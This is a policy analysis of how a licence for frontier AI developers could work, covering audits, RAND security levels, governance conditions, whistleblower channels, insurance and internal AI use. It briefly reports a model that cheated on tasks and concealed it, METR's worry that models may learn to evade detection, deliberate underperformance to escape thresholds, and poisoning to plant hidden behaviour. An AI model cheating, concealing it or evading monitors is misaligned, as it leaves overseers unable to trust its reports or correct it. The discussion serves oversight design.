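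Capability-linked conditions leave the hardest question, whether a model has crossed the threshold, to the company, even though they look record-based. For example, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold in its framework related to speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3. METR's figure was for a stronger internal model, but thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of the system card, considers the two models reasonably close and objects to the decision. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on a biological threshold, but without knowing what result would have crossed it.

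An inspector could confirm that Anthropic made an assessment and that the right people approved it. If the company concluded that a model was below the threshold, the framework would require no further steps, and the inspector would find nothing wrong in the record even if that conclusion was incorrect.

A legislator can avoid the need for testing by applying a condition to every model, whatever its capabilities. A regulator can use records to check whether a company has met the condition "encrypt the weights of every model", but would need to test models to apply "encrypt the weights of any model that could help build a biological weapon". The broader condition also covers harmless models, which matters little for encryption but much more for a ban on open release.

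### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, divides outside checks in nearly the same way. A compliance auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible had real authority. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, and could not hold a financial stake in the developer or accept payment that depended on the result.

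Most of these requirements can be judged without testing a model. The exception is that each framework must set risk thresholds and say how the company checks its models against them. The auditor can establish that the company ran the check it promised, but the bill does not require the auditor to judge whether the result was correct.

Under the bill, the adequacy assessment of very large developers would require a licensed verifier to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier finding. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

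Two verifiers could examine the same company and disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the risk because one counted cheating as failure and the other left it out. The company could not reasonably know beforehand which answer it would get. A failed compliance audit is a much firmer basis for acting against a licence, because the audit checks whether the company kept a promise it wrote itself.

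One option in Anthropic's June framework for governments would let an agency act on four kinds of violation. Three are procedural: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, and an evaluator with too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator's, that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. One proposed protection against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

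The official would then only have to check whether such a finding existed, which a court could review easily. But an evaluator would still have to make the finding, and the company would usually choose that evaluator. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Without a safeguard like this, evaluators would rarely make the finding that the fourth violation requires, however dangerous the models became.

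### Compliance on paper

Under a licence made up only of record-based conditions, a company could vet its staff, keep perfect logs and report every incident on time while its models became far more dangerous. On the same ARC-AGI-3 harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, only a few months apart. A company can make a jump like that and still meet every condition of such a licence.

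Companies would also have a reason to focus on what inspectors check. A safety team that spends its week preparing audit evidence has less time to find out why a model behaves strangely. A vague framework could have the same effect, since a company can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

The objection is right that such a licence can't establish that a model is safe, but this is a less convincing reason to leave these conditions out, because some of them reduce risk directly. For example, security that stops a thief from copying the weights works whatever the model can do. These conditions can also provide evidence that tests don't. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI's methods had detected Sol's cheating and concealment. It also credited OpenAI for not training the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, monitoring internal use extensively, and sharing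 incidents with METR. An inspector could check the first two practices from training and monitoring records, and the third from correspondence.

METR also warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It wrote that ordinary tests before release could not rule this out, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems. A licence could guarantee that access, but an evaluator working by invitation can't. METR's review depended on what OpenAI chose to provide, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop it publishing conclusions based on confidential information.

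But a regulator that looked only at records might take a fall in incident reports as good news, when METR's warning suggests it might be bad news. Someone with technical knowledge has to interpret the records, which sometimes requires testing the model. Record-based conditions are therefore a good minimum for a licence and the main grounds for penalising a company, but a government relying on them alone would not know when to investigate further.

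### How strict security should be

The other objection is that a regulator can't set the right level of security without knowing what a model can do. Anthropic recommends security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", and those consequences depend mostly on the model's abilities. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted saved copies of its models to prepare for Astra's hacking ability. A regulator without the test results would have had less reason to demand such measures.

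Supporters of entity-based regulation could reply that strictness can scale with size and spending, much as the FRONTIER Act's duties do. This works fairly well for the largest companies. Spending is a rough guide to model capability, and a developer spending billions a year can afford strong security even if its current model doesn't need it. A regulator that assumes every company in the top band holds a dangerous model will sometimes be wrong, but that seems acceptable when the band contains only five to ten companies.

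The approach fails first for small companies with strong models. A fast follower that spends $150 million a year would fall into the lowest band, however close its model came to the leader's, so thieves would prefer to steal from it. OpenAI spends enough that the approach would have covered o3-mini, the small model that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite against compute thresholds, but the next such model could come from a smaller company.

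Spending also responds slowly, because the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold for the top band is a three-year total. A company that spent $1 billion in each of the first two years and $6 billion in the third would total

$1 billion + $1 billion + $6 billion = $8 billion,

so it would still be in the lower band just after paying for its most powerful model. A shorter period would help, though no spending figure can show that one training run went unexpectedly well.

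Tests could correct some of these errors if they were only allowed to raise the requirement. Spending would set a minimum level of security. A finding of dangerous ability, from the company or an outside evaluator, would raise that level, but a low score would never reduce it. This uses evaluations for what they do best, which is finding dangerous abilities, and a company would gain nothing from having its model underperform to escape the minimum. The company could still avoid the higher level by not looking for dangerous abilities, so the licence would have to require specified tests, run with a specified amount of effort. An inspector could also check from records whether the company had met that condition.

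This would not solve the problem of the $150 million company, which would face a low minimum even though outsiders might not have tested its models' abilities. Treating every developer as if it held the most dangerous model would close that gap, but it would also forbid anyone to publish weights, even for a harmless model.

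## Security conditions

If a company's spending sets its minimum level of security, the licence still has to specify what that level requires. The usual reference is a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, with five security levels ranked by the attackers each could stop.

### What a developer has to protect

A frontier developer's most valuable single asset is its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and know-how, but someone who has the finished weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's controls. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are part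 of the weights, so a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. An unreleased model may be an even better target, since it can be stronger than anything on the market.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, write that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years of progress could match a model that took 10^26 operations with only

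10^26 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

operations, well under the threshold in the three state laws. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing the transfer. A researcher can explain a valuable method in a half-hour call.

Training systems need protection from tampering as well as theft, because an intruder could alter the training data or code to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. RAND's levels for weights cover only theft and copying. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers RAND's highest level, also protects the inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model. Anthropic's June proposal to lawmakers would cover the whole development environment, including outside evaluators who receive versions of a model with reduced safeguards.

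### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. Every RAND security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Encryption, access controls, multifactor login |
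| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, central storage, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, output limits built into hardware, about 100 security staff |
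| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

RAND wrote that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed to stop, but that a level 5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. The *SL5 Standard* describes the level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

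The experts largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 and argued over details at level 3. Above level 3 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A regulator could therefore defend a level 3 condition in court more easily than a level 5 one, though level 5 covers the attackers that governments worry about most.

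### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required.

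The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. None of these judgements comes from a regulator with the right to inspect, but they agree fairly closely. Anthropic's admission is more credible because it is against the company's interest.

The companies' security promises are looser than RAND's scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The policy covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques, but not state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. The evaluation faulted it for setting no measurable security threshold.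 Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the August risk report shows that the company had not closed the gap in its defences against state hackers. OpenAI tightened security for Astra voluntarily, which doesn't oblige it to keep the measures in place.

SB 53 sets no minimum security level. A large developer must follow the measures in its own framework for securing unreleased model weights against outsiders and its own staff, so a company that accurately described level 2 security and maintained it would comply. A licence could require a minimum level.

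### Level 3 as licence conditions

Level 3 is a sensible place to start because it is the lowest level that covers insider threats, and the leading companies are already close to meeting it. RAND warned that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislator would have to adapt them. The table shows what an adapted version might look like. Its logging and breach-reporting measures come from level 2, which level 3 includes.

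| Condition | RAND's benchmark | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | At most 100 who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | Live permissions, against the approved list |
| Central storage | A few centrally managed locations and no private copies | The inventory, and a search for stray copies |
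| Logging | A record of every sensitive interaction that nobody can edit | A sample of entries against approvals, and an attempt to alter a test entry |
| Hardware | Separate machines for weights and keys, behind at least two locked doors or guard posts | The machines and the building |
| Insider threats | Monitoring of access, a channel for reporting suspicions, regular staff screening | Programme records, and what followed each alert |
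| Outside penetration test | An elite external team with access to the design, the code and staff credentials | The contract, the findings and the dates of repairs |
| Reporting a theft | Severe breaches, even suspected ones, go to law enforcement | When the company first had grounds for suspicion, and when it reported |

The numbers in such conditions need care. Level 3 gives researchers several ways to work with weights they can't simply copy, one of which is to limit how much data can leave the protected system. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 accounts could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. RAND also advises treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because a compressed or partial copy might still be dangerous. A one-terabyte model would then count as 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove that much, but if an intruder controlled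 all 50 accounts it would take

100 GB ÷ (50 × 1 GB per month) = 2 months.

Elsewhere RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. For the same model that is 10 gigabytes, so stealing the weights would take at least ten years. A licence should limit the company's total output, because a limit per person gets weaker with every account added.

RAND sets no deadline for reporting a theft of weights, so the licence would have to set one. Anthropic proposes 15 days, and the FRONTIER Act 72 hours. Nobody can take back stolen weights, but other developers could look for the same intruder and the government could warn likely targets. Both steps would help much more in the first three days than after two weeks. A company could send a short notice within 72 hours and the details later. The logging condition supports the reporting deadline, because a company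 with poor logs may not discover the theft at all.

Algorithmic secrets need their own list of security conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for them, parallel to those for model weights, and consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Their main tool is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At level 3, a company would classify its research by sensitivity, list the members of each compartment and monitor information passing between compartments. An inspector could compare those lists with actual access to documents and code, but could not establish that nobody had described a method to a friend at a conference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats involving people as the highest priority.

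### Why a penetration test examines the company

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into the company, perhaps through a password, a careless supplier or a data-centre door, and report how far they got. Unlike a model evaluation, this tests the company's defences, so the result would be much the same whether its model was dangerous or harmless. The same is true of monitoring for insiders who might sabotage safety systems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note.

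A security test can still use the model as a way into the company's systems. One of the 38 attack methods RAND lists uses a prompt to make the system around a model run unauthorised code. But the flaw found would then be in the company's software, which its engineers can repair.

As with evaluations, a clean penetration test doesn't prove that a company is secure, because the testers may have had too little time, money or skill. RAND's benchmark deals with this partly by requiring an outside team that can simulate a serious attacker, has substantial funding and receives employee credentials to test what a dishonest employee could do. At level 3, a company must also have two independent layers of defence, and RAND counts the whole system as having failed if either layer fails its test.

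A licence that penalised a company whenever its testers broke in would encourage companies to hire lenient testers. It would be better to require tests of a specified standard and penalise companies that don't fix the weaknesses found. Anthropic's proposal is close to this, since developers would report to the agency the categories of weaknesses found and their progress on repairs. Because the reports would leave out technical details, the agency also wouldn't build up a file of unrepaired weaknesses that would be worth stealing.

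### What security costs

Strict security slows research. Level 3 requires a security review before any sensitive action, and RAND accepts that the delay may be significant. Level 3 would also slow some safety work, because many existing tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, need full access to the weights and so would not meet the benchmark. A company could move this work to an isolated room, but that costs more and suits only small groups.

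RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could have access to model weights. Some said that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. For algorithmic secrets, the burden grows sharply after level 3. Level 5 would mean no remote work on the protected methods, restrictions on travel and possibly living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides mostly accepted that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified it. Above level 3, a company might also be unable to comply alone, since RAND expects level 5 to require help from national security agencies. A government that required this level of security would have to provide that help.

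Fixed rules also become outdated. RAND expects its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and notes that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Attackers are also improving. A criminal gang using a model with Astra's hacking ability might perform like a level 4 attacker, so a licence tied to the level 3 measures of 2024 could protect less each year. Vaguer wording would be hard to enforce, so the best compromise is probably to write central storage, access lists and tamper-proof logs into the licence, and let the supervisor update figures such as output limits and repair deadlines.

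Security requirements are a heavier burden for smaller companies. RAND's level 3 requires a security team of at least 24 people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A company of 5,000 would need 250, while a company of 100 would need 24, nearly a quarter of its staff. At an assumed $400,000 a person, those 24 would cost $9.6 million a year, or 6.4 per cent of a $150 million research budget. Renting secure facilities could reduce this cost. A small company might also reasonably start at level 2, unless evidence that its model was dangerous raised the requirement.

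The most serious limitation of security conditions is that they do not prevent harm from authorised use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. They did so through user accounts, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented it. Distillation does not require a break-in either. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in September 2026 that six companies based in China had used it on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Level 3 helps a little here because it includes monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries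 across many users.

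## Conditions on management, staff and finances

Good security can protect a model from theft, but the developer's managers decide whether to release it, how closely to monitor it and when to change the safety framework. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants face the same problem, and they set conditions on a company's managers and finances. An inspector could check most of these conditions from records.

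| Condition | Where it already exists | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer who reports to the board | Large American banks | Appointment papers, board minutes, dates of any vacancy |
| Board safety committee | Large American banks | Minutes, the information members received, staff and budget |
| Approval before weakening the safety framework | Emergency and security plans at nuclear plants | The old and new texts and the date of the application |
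| Protected channel to the regulator | American securities firms | Employment and exit agreements, and what followed each report |
| Approved, accountable managers | British banks | Each manager's written duties and references |
| Background checks and fitness for duty | American nuclear plants | Completed checks, test results, shift records |
| Insurance, reserves or a shutdown fund | American nuclear plants | Policies, audited accounts, the balance of the fund |

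### A risk officer and a safety committee

Ball and Ramakrishnan list appointing a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as a possible duty for a covered developer, though they don't endorse it. The Federal Reserve requires the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board, which an independent director must chair. If the chief executive overrules the officer, the officer can take the dispute to the committee.

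The evidence from banking on chief risk officers is fairly encouraging. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that American banking groups with stronger and more independent risk management before the 2008 crisis were less exposed to rare, very large losses. Cautious banks may also be more likely to choose strong risk officers, so the officer's own effect is hard to isolate. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed the following March. A licence should therefore limit how long the post can stay empty, which an inspector can check from personnel records.

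California's attorney general already has an agreement of this kind with OpenAI, which in 2025 wanted to reorganise its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. Charity law gave the attorney general power over the nonprofit's assets, and he agreed not to object to the plan in return for the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

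It was hard to find out whether the committee uses these powers. In an interview for The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would not say whether it had ever halted a release. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony. A licence could give an inspector access to the committee's minutes, so that regulators could learn of such delays without a lawsuit.

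Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the company. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general that within a year at least two directors, including the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had named only one, Kolter.

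A condition that listed the committee's powers but not its resources would not address this weakness. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. Ten technical staff for the committee would therefore cost about $10 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The delays to releases would probably cost more, but Kolter did not say how long they lasted.

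The White House accord contains a weaker version of this condition. Each signer would have an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. No agency supervises compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to "aim" for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify" its recommendations later, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would have to address internal governance, so she could probably require a risk officer and a committee without further legislation.

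### Approval before a framework gets weaker

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

California's SB 53, already in force, required Anthropic only to publish the new version and its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would also require only a published justification within 30 days after the change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants minimum federal standards for every covered developer's framework, which would have stopped the change only if the new policy fell below them. A board committee might not have helped either, because Anthropic's earlier policy already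 required the board to approve changes.

Of these conditions, only prior approval would have let someone outside the company block the rewrite. American nuclear plants already work under such a rule. A plant must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before changing its emergency plan, unless it has analysed the change and shown that the plan remains as effective. A similar rule covers its security plan. It is hard to say how much safety this adds, since the NRC regulates so much else about a plant, but the rule at least puts the burden of proof on the operator.

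An official could have applied this rule to Anthropic by comparing its old and new policies, because the new one dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic could have replied that the new policy was better overall, since it added regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. The regulator should therefore compare individual commitments, so that a company cannot replace a binding promise with reports. Changes to risk thresholds would be harder to judge, and the regulator would probably need test results to assess them.

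The best argument against prior approval is that companies will make fewer promises if they can't easily withdraw them. Anthropic's pause pledge was voluntary, and the company might never have made it if withdrawing it had required approval. Minimum standards would limit the damage, because a cautious company could not promise less than the minimum. Competition would also be a weaker reason to withdraw promises if the same condition applied to every American frontier developer, though foreign ones could still move ahead.

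A licence could limit delay by giving the regulator 30 days to object to a weaker safety framework, after which the change would count as approved. It would also need an exception for urgent changes that make the framework stricter. OpenAI already has to give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before its nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and he can hire experts to review the plan at the nonprofit's expense.

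OpenAI's recent conduct is a harder case for an approval condition, because the company did not formally weaken its main framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the new one omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability, makes outside input optional and largely leaves out internal deployment. California can penalise OpenAI for violating the newer document. A condition that covered only changes to an existing framework would not have applied, so the licence would have to cover every safety commitment a developer has published.

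An inspector could find another problem with the older document by checking dates. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain noted in September that the company had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. It had meant to add safeguards for models at the critical level before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as critical in hacking ability without having done so. OpenAI could still have kept its yearly promise with a review that led to no changes, so the inspector would ask for a dated record of the review.

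### A protected channel to the regulator

Existing state laws protect some employees who report problems, but a licence could require every developer to let any employee or contractor speak to the regulator without the company's knowledge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies from using contracts to stop people reporting to it. It also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

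There is reasonable evidence that employees find things that inspectors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The sample excludes frauds that nobody discovered. The SEC's whistleblower payment programme, which began in 2011, had paid out more than $2 billion by 2024.

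Those payments would not work well in frontier AI. The maximum penalty for a first violation under the three state laws is $1 million, and 30 per cent of that is $300,000, less than a third of a year's pay at Thomas's rate. A researcher would be risking a career for that amount, so anonymity and protection from retaliation would probably matter more than payment unless Congress set much larger penalties.

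The condition would have applied to OpenAI in 2024. Until May of that year, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. An inspector could have found the practice much earlier by reading the standard exit agreement. A licence could also have made it a violation to include any clause that restricted reports to the regulator.

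A regulator would also have to protect what it learned, because a report about a dangerous training method might contain an algorithmic secret. It would need staff to sort the reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

### Named managers and licensed safety officers

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after few senior bankers faced personal penalties for the financial crisis. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a top role. It must first satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and collect references covering the past six years. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager, but only if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable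 steps to prevent the breach.

In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Few such cases have followed. In a survey by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that run the regime, nearly all the firms that answered thought it had improved behaviour. That is weak evidence, because the firms were telling a regulator that its rules worked. The regime is also slow, with regulators having had up to three months to decide on each appointment. In 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve the administrative burden.

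Only a few people at a frontier developer can approve a release or a risky evaluation, so a similar condition would cover few managers. It would require the company to record who makes each decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a group of senior staff responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework, which California can enforce, does not give them that responsibility.

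In July 2026, Thomas proposed that a self-regulatory organisation license safety officers. Such an organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Anyone who signed off on the evaluations the organisation required might need a licence. Safety officers from all the companies would form a committee with direct access to the organisation's board. The licence would make officers personally accountable, and they could take it to another employer, as an actuary can.

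There are so few frontier developers, though, that an officer who refused to sign an evaluation would have few other places to work. There is also no agreement on what such an officer should have to know, because the tests are still so unsettled. The licence could at first depend only on conduct, so that an officer would lose it for knowingly signing a false statement. But the officer would sign only the evaluation, while a chief executive under pressure from investors might decide on the release. The British rule seems the better starting point because it applies to the person with the power to decide.

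Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would create criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. An engineer who turned off a monitor to fix a fault could face those penalties, and would have a strong reason to hide the mistake. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots report unintentional errors confidentially and giving them some protection from penalties.

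A fitness test also gives the government influence over who runs a company. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which had signed the White House accord. Its board had begun investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to bring him back. Under a fitness test, the regulator would have had to assess the security concern and give written reasons, which would have made a political decision easier to challenge. But a president who controlled the regulator could have used the test to remove a chief executive he disliked. The law should therefore limit the grounds for refusal to matters such as dishonesty, proven incompetence or a specific security risk.

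### Background checks and fitness for duty

American nuclear plants check the identity, past jobs, credit and criminal record of anyone who wants to enter their protected areas without an escort, and assess them psychologically. Managers and colleagues then have to report worrying behaviour. A separate fitness-for-duty programme requires the number of random drug and alcohol tests each year to equal at least half the workforce. Most operators and other key staff can work no more than 16 hours in any 24.

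Fewer than 1 per cent of drug and alcohol tests come back positive, which may mean that the programme deters people or that few would have failed anyway. Vetting has not stopped every insider. In 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel plant in Belgium. The damage kept the reactor shut for months, and investigators suspected sabotage by an insider.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe nuclear-style oversight as the strict end of what a law might demand, but a licence could borrow the background checks alone. It could apply them to people with access to model weights. Under RAND's three level 3 limits on access, the checks would cover at most

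100 + 50 + 20 = 170

people, even if no name appeared on two lists. A company should add the staff who can alter its monitoring and security systems, because a saboteur there would not need the weights. Random drug tests seem harder to justify. A drunk reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, while a company can require a second person to approve any dangerous change to its code. Limits on working hours make more sense, at least for staff on call to stop a misbehaving agent.

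The choice of check matters most for foreign researchers. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive hacking and biological tests. The background checks used at nuclear plants don't require American citizenship. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but requiring clearances for all model development would still exclude many of the best researchers, and some would take their knowledge to foreign competitors. Clearances are easier to defend for the small teams that handle classified tests. Everyone else with sensitive access could go through a background check that applied the same standard to citizens and foreigners,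 and new staff could work on less sensitive projects until their checks were complete.

### Insurance, reserves and an orderly shutdown

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. But victims could collect only what the company was able to pay, and a developer that depends on investors' money might have little left by the time a court ruled.

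American nuclear law deals with this by requiring money in advance. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors, about 95 in total, must contribute up to roughly $166 million for each:

95 × $166 million ≈ $15.8 billion.

Seven frontier developers would have to pledge nearly $2.3 billion each to match that second layer. Insurers have paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. No American accident has used the shared second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. Even at full size it might be far too small, because Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, several times the American total.

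An inspector could confirm that a developer has an insurance policy by reading it, but the insurer would have to estimate the risk with little loss history for frontier AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing already makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs. That secrecy would also make it hard for insurers to assess risk, so they would probably ask for model evaluations before quoting a price. If no insurer would sell enough cover, a requirement to buy it would amount to a ban.

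A legislator could avoid this by basing the amount on a company's size and letting the company cover it with insurance, cash or a guarantee from its parent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes damage above $1 billion, which would be a natural starting figure for the largest companies. A company with a $150 million research budget could not set aside nearly that much. A smaller reserve would pay for smaller accidents but leave victims of a disaster mostly uncompensated.

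An orderly shutdown is much cheaper to fund. Nuclear operators must set aside money to dismantle their reactors, usually in a trust that they can't spend on anything else, and report on it to the NRC every two years. Several owners, including that of Maine Yankee, have completed the job. A bankrupt AI developer would still have model weights to guard and customers who needed time to switch. At the staffing RAND recommends for level 3 and an assumed $400,000 a person, a company of 5,000 would need about

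250 × $400,000 × 2 = $200 million

to keep its security team for two years. The weights would also be among the first things its creditors wanted to sell. A licence could forbid their transfer to anyone without a licence of their own, but Congress would be wise to write that ban into the statute, because a bankruptcy court might otherwise put the creditors first.

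## Rules for AI used inside the company and for AI research done by AI

Background checks and named managers cover the people who can change a frontier developer's models. AI agents now make many of those changes too, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and often running on models that nobody outside the company has used. A licence therefore needs conditions for agents as well as staff.

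### Why release is the wrong starting point

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. A developer has to publish its report on a new model only when it deploys the model. Product law usually works this way, because most products can't hurt the public until somebody sells them.

Developers may use a frontier model internally for weeks or months before announcing or releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release in 2023.

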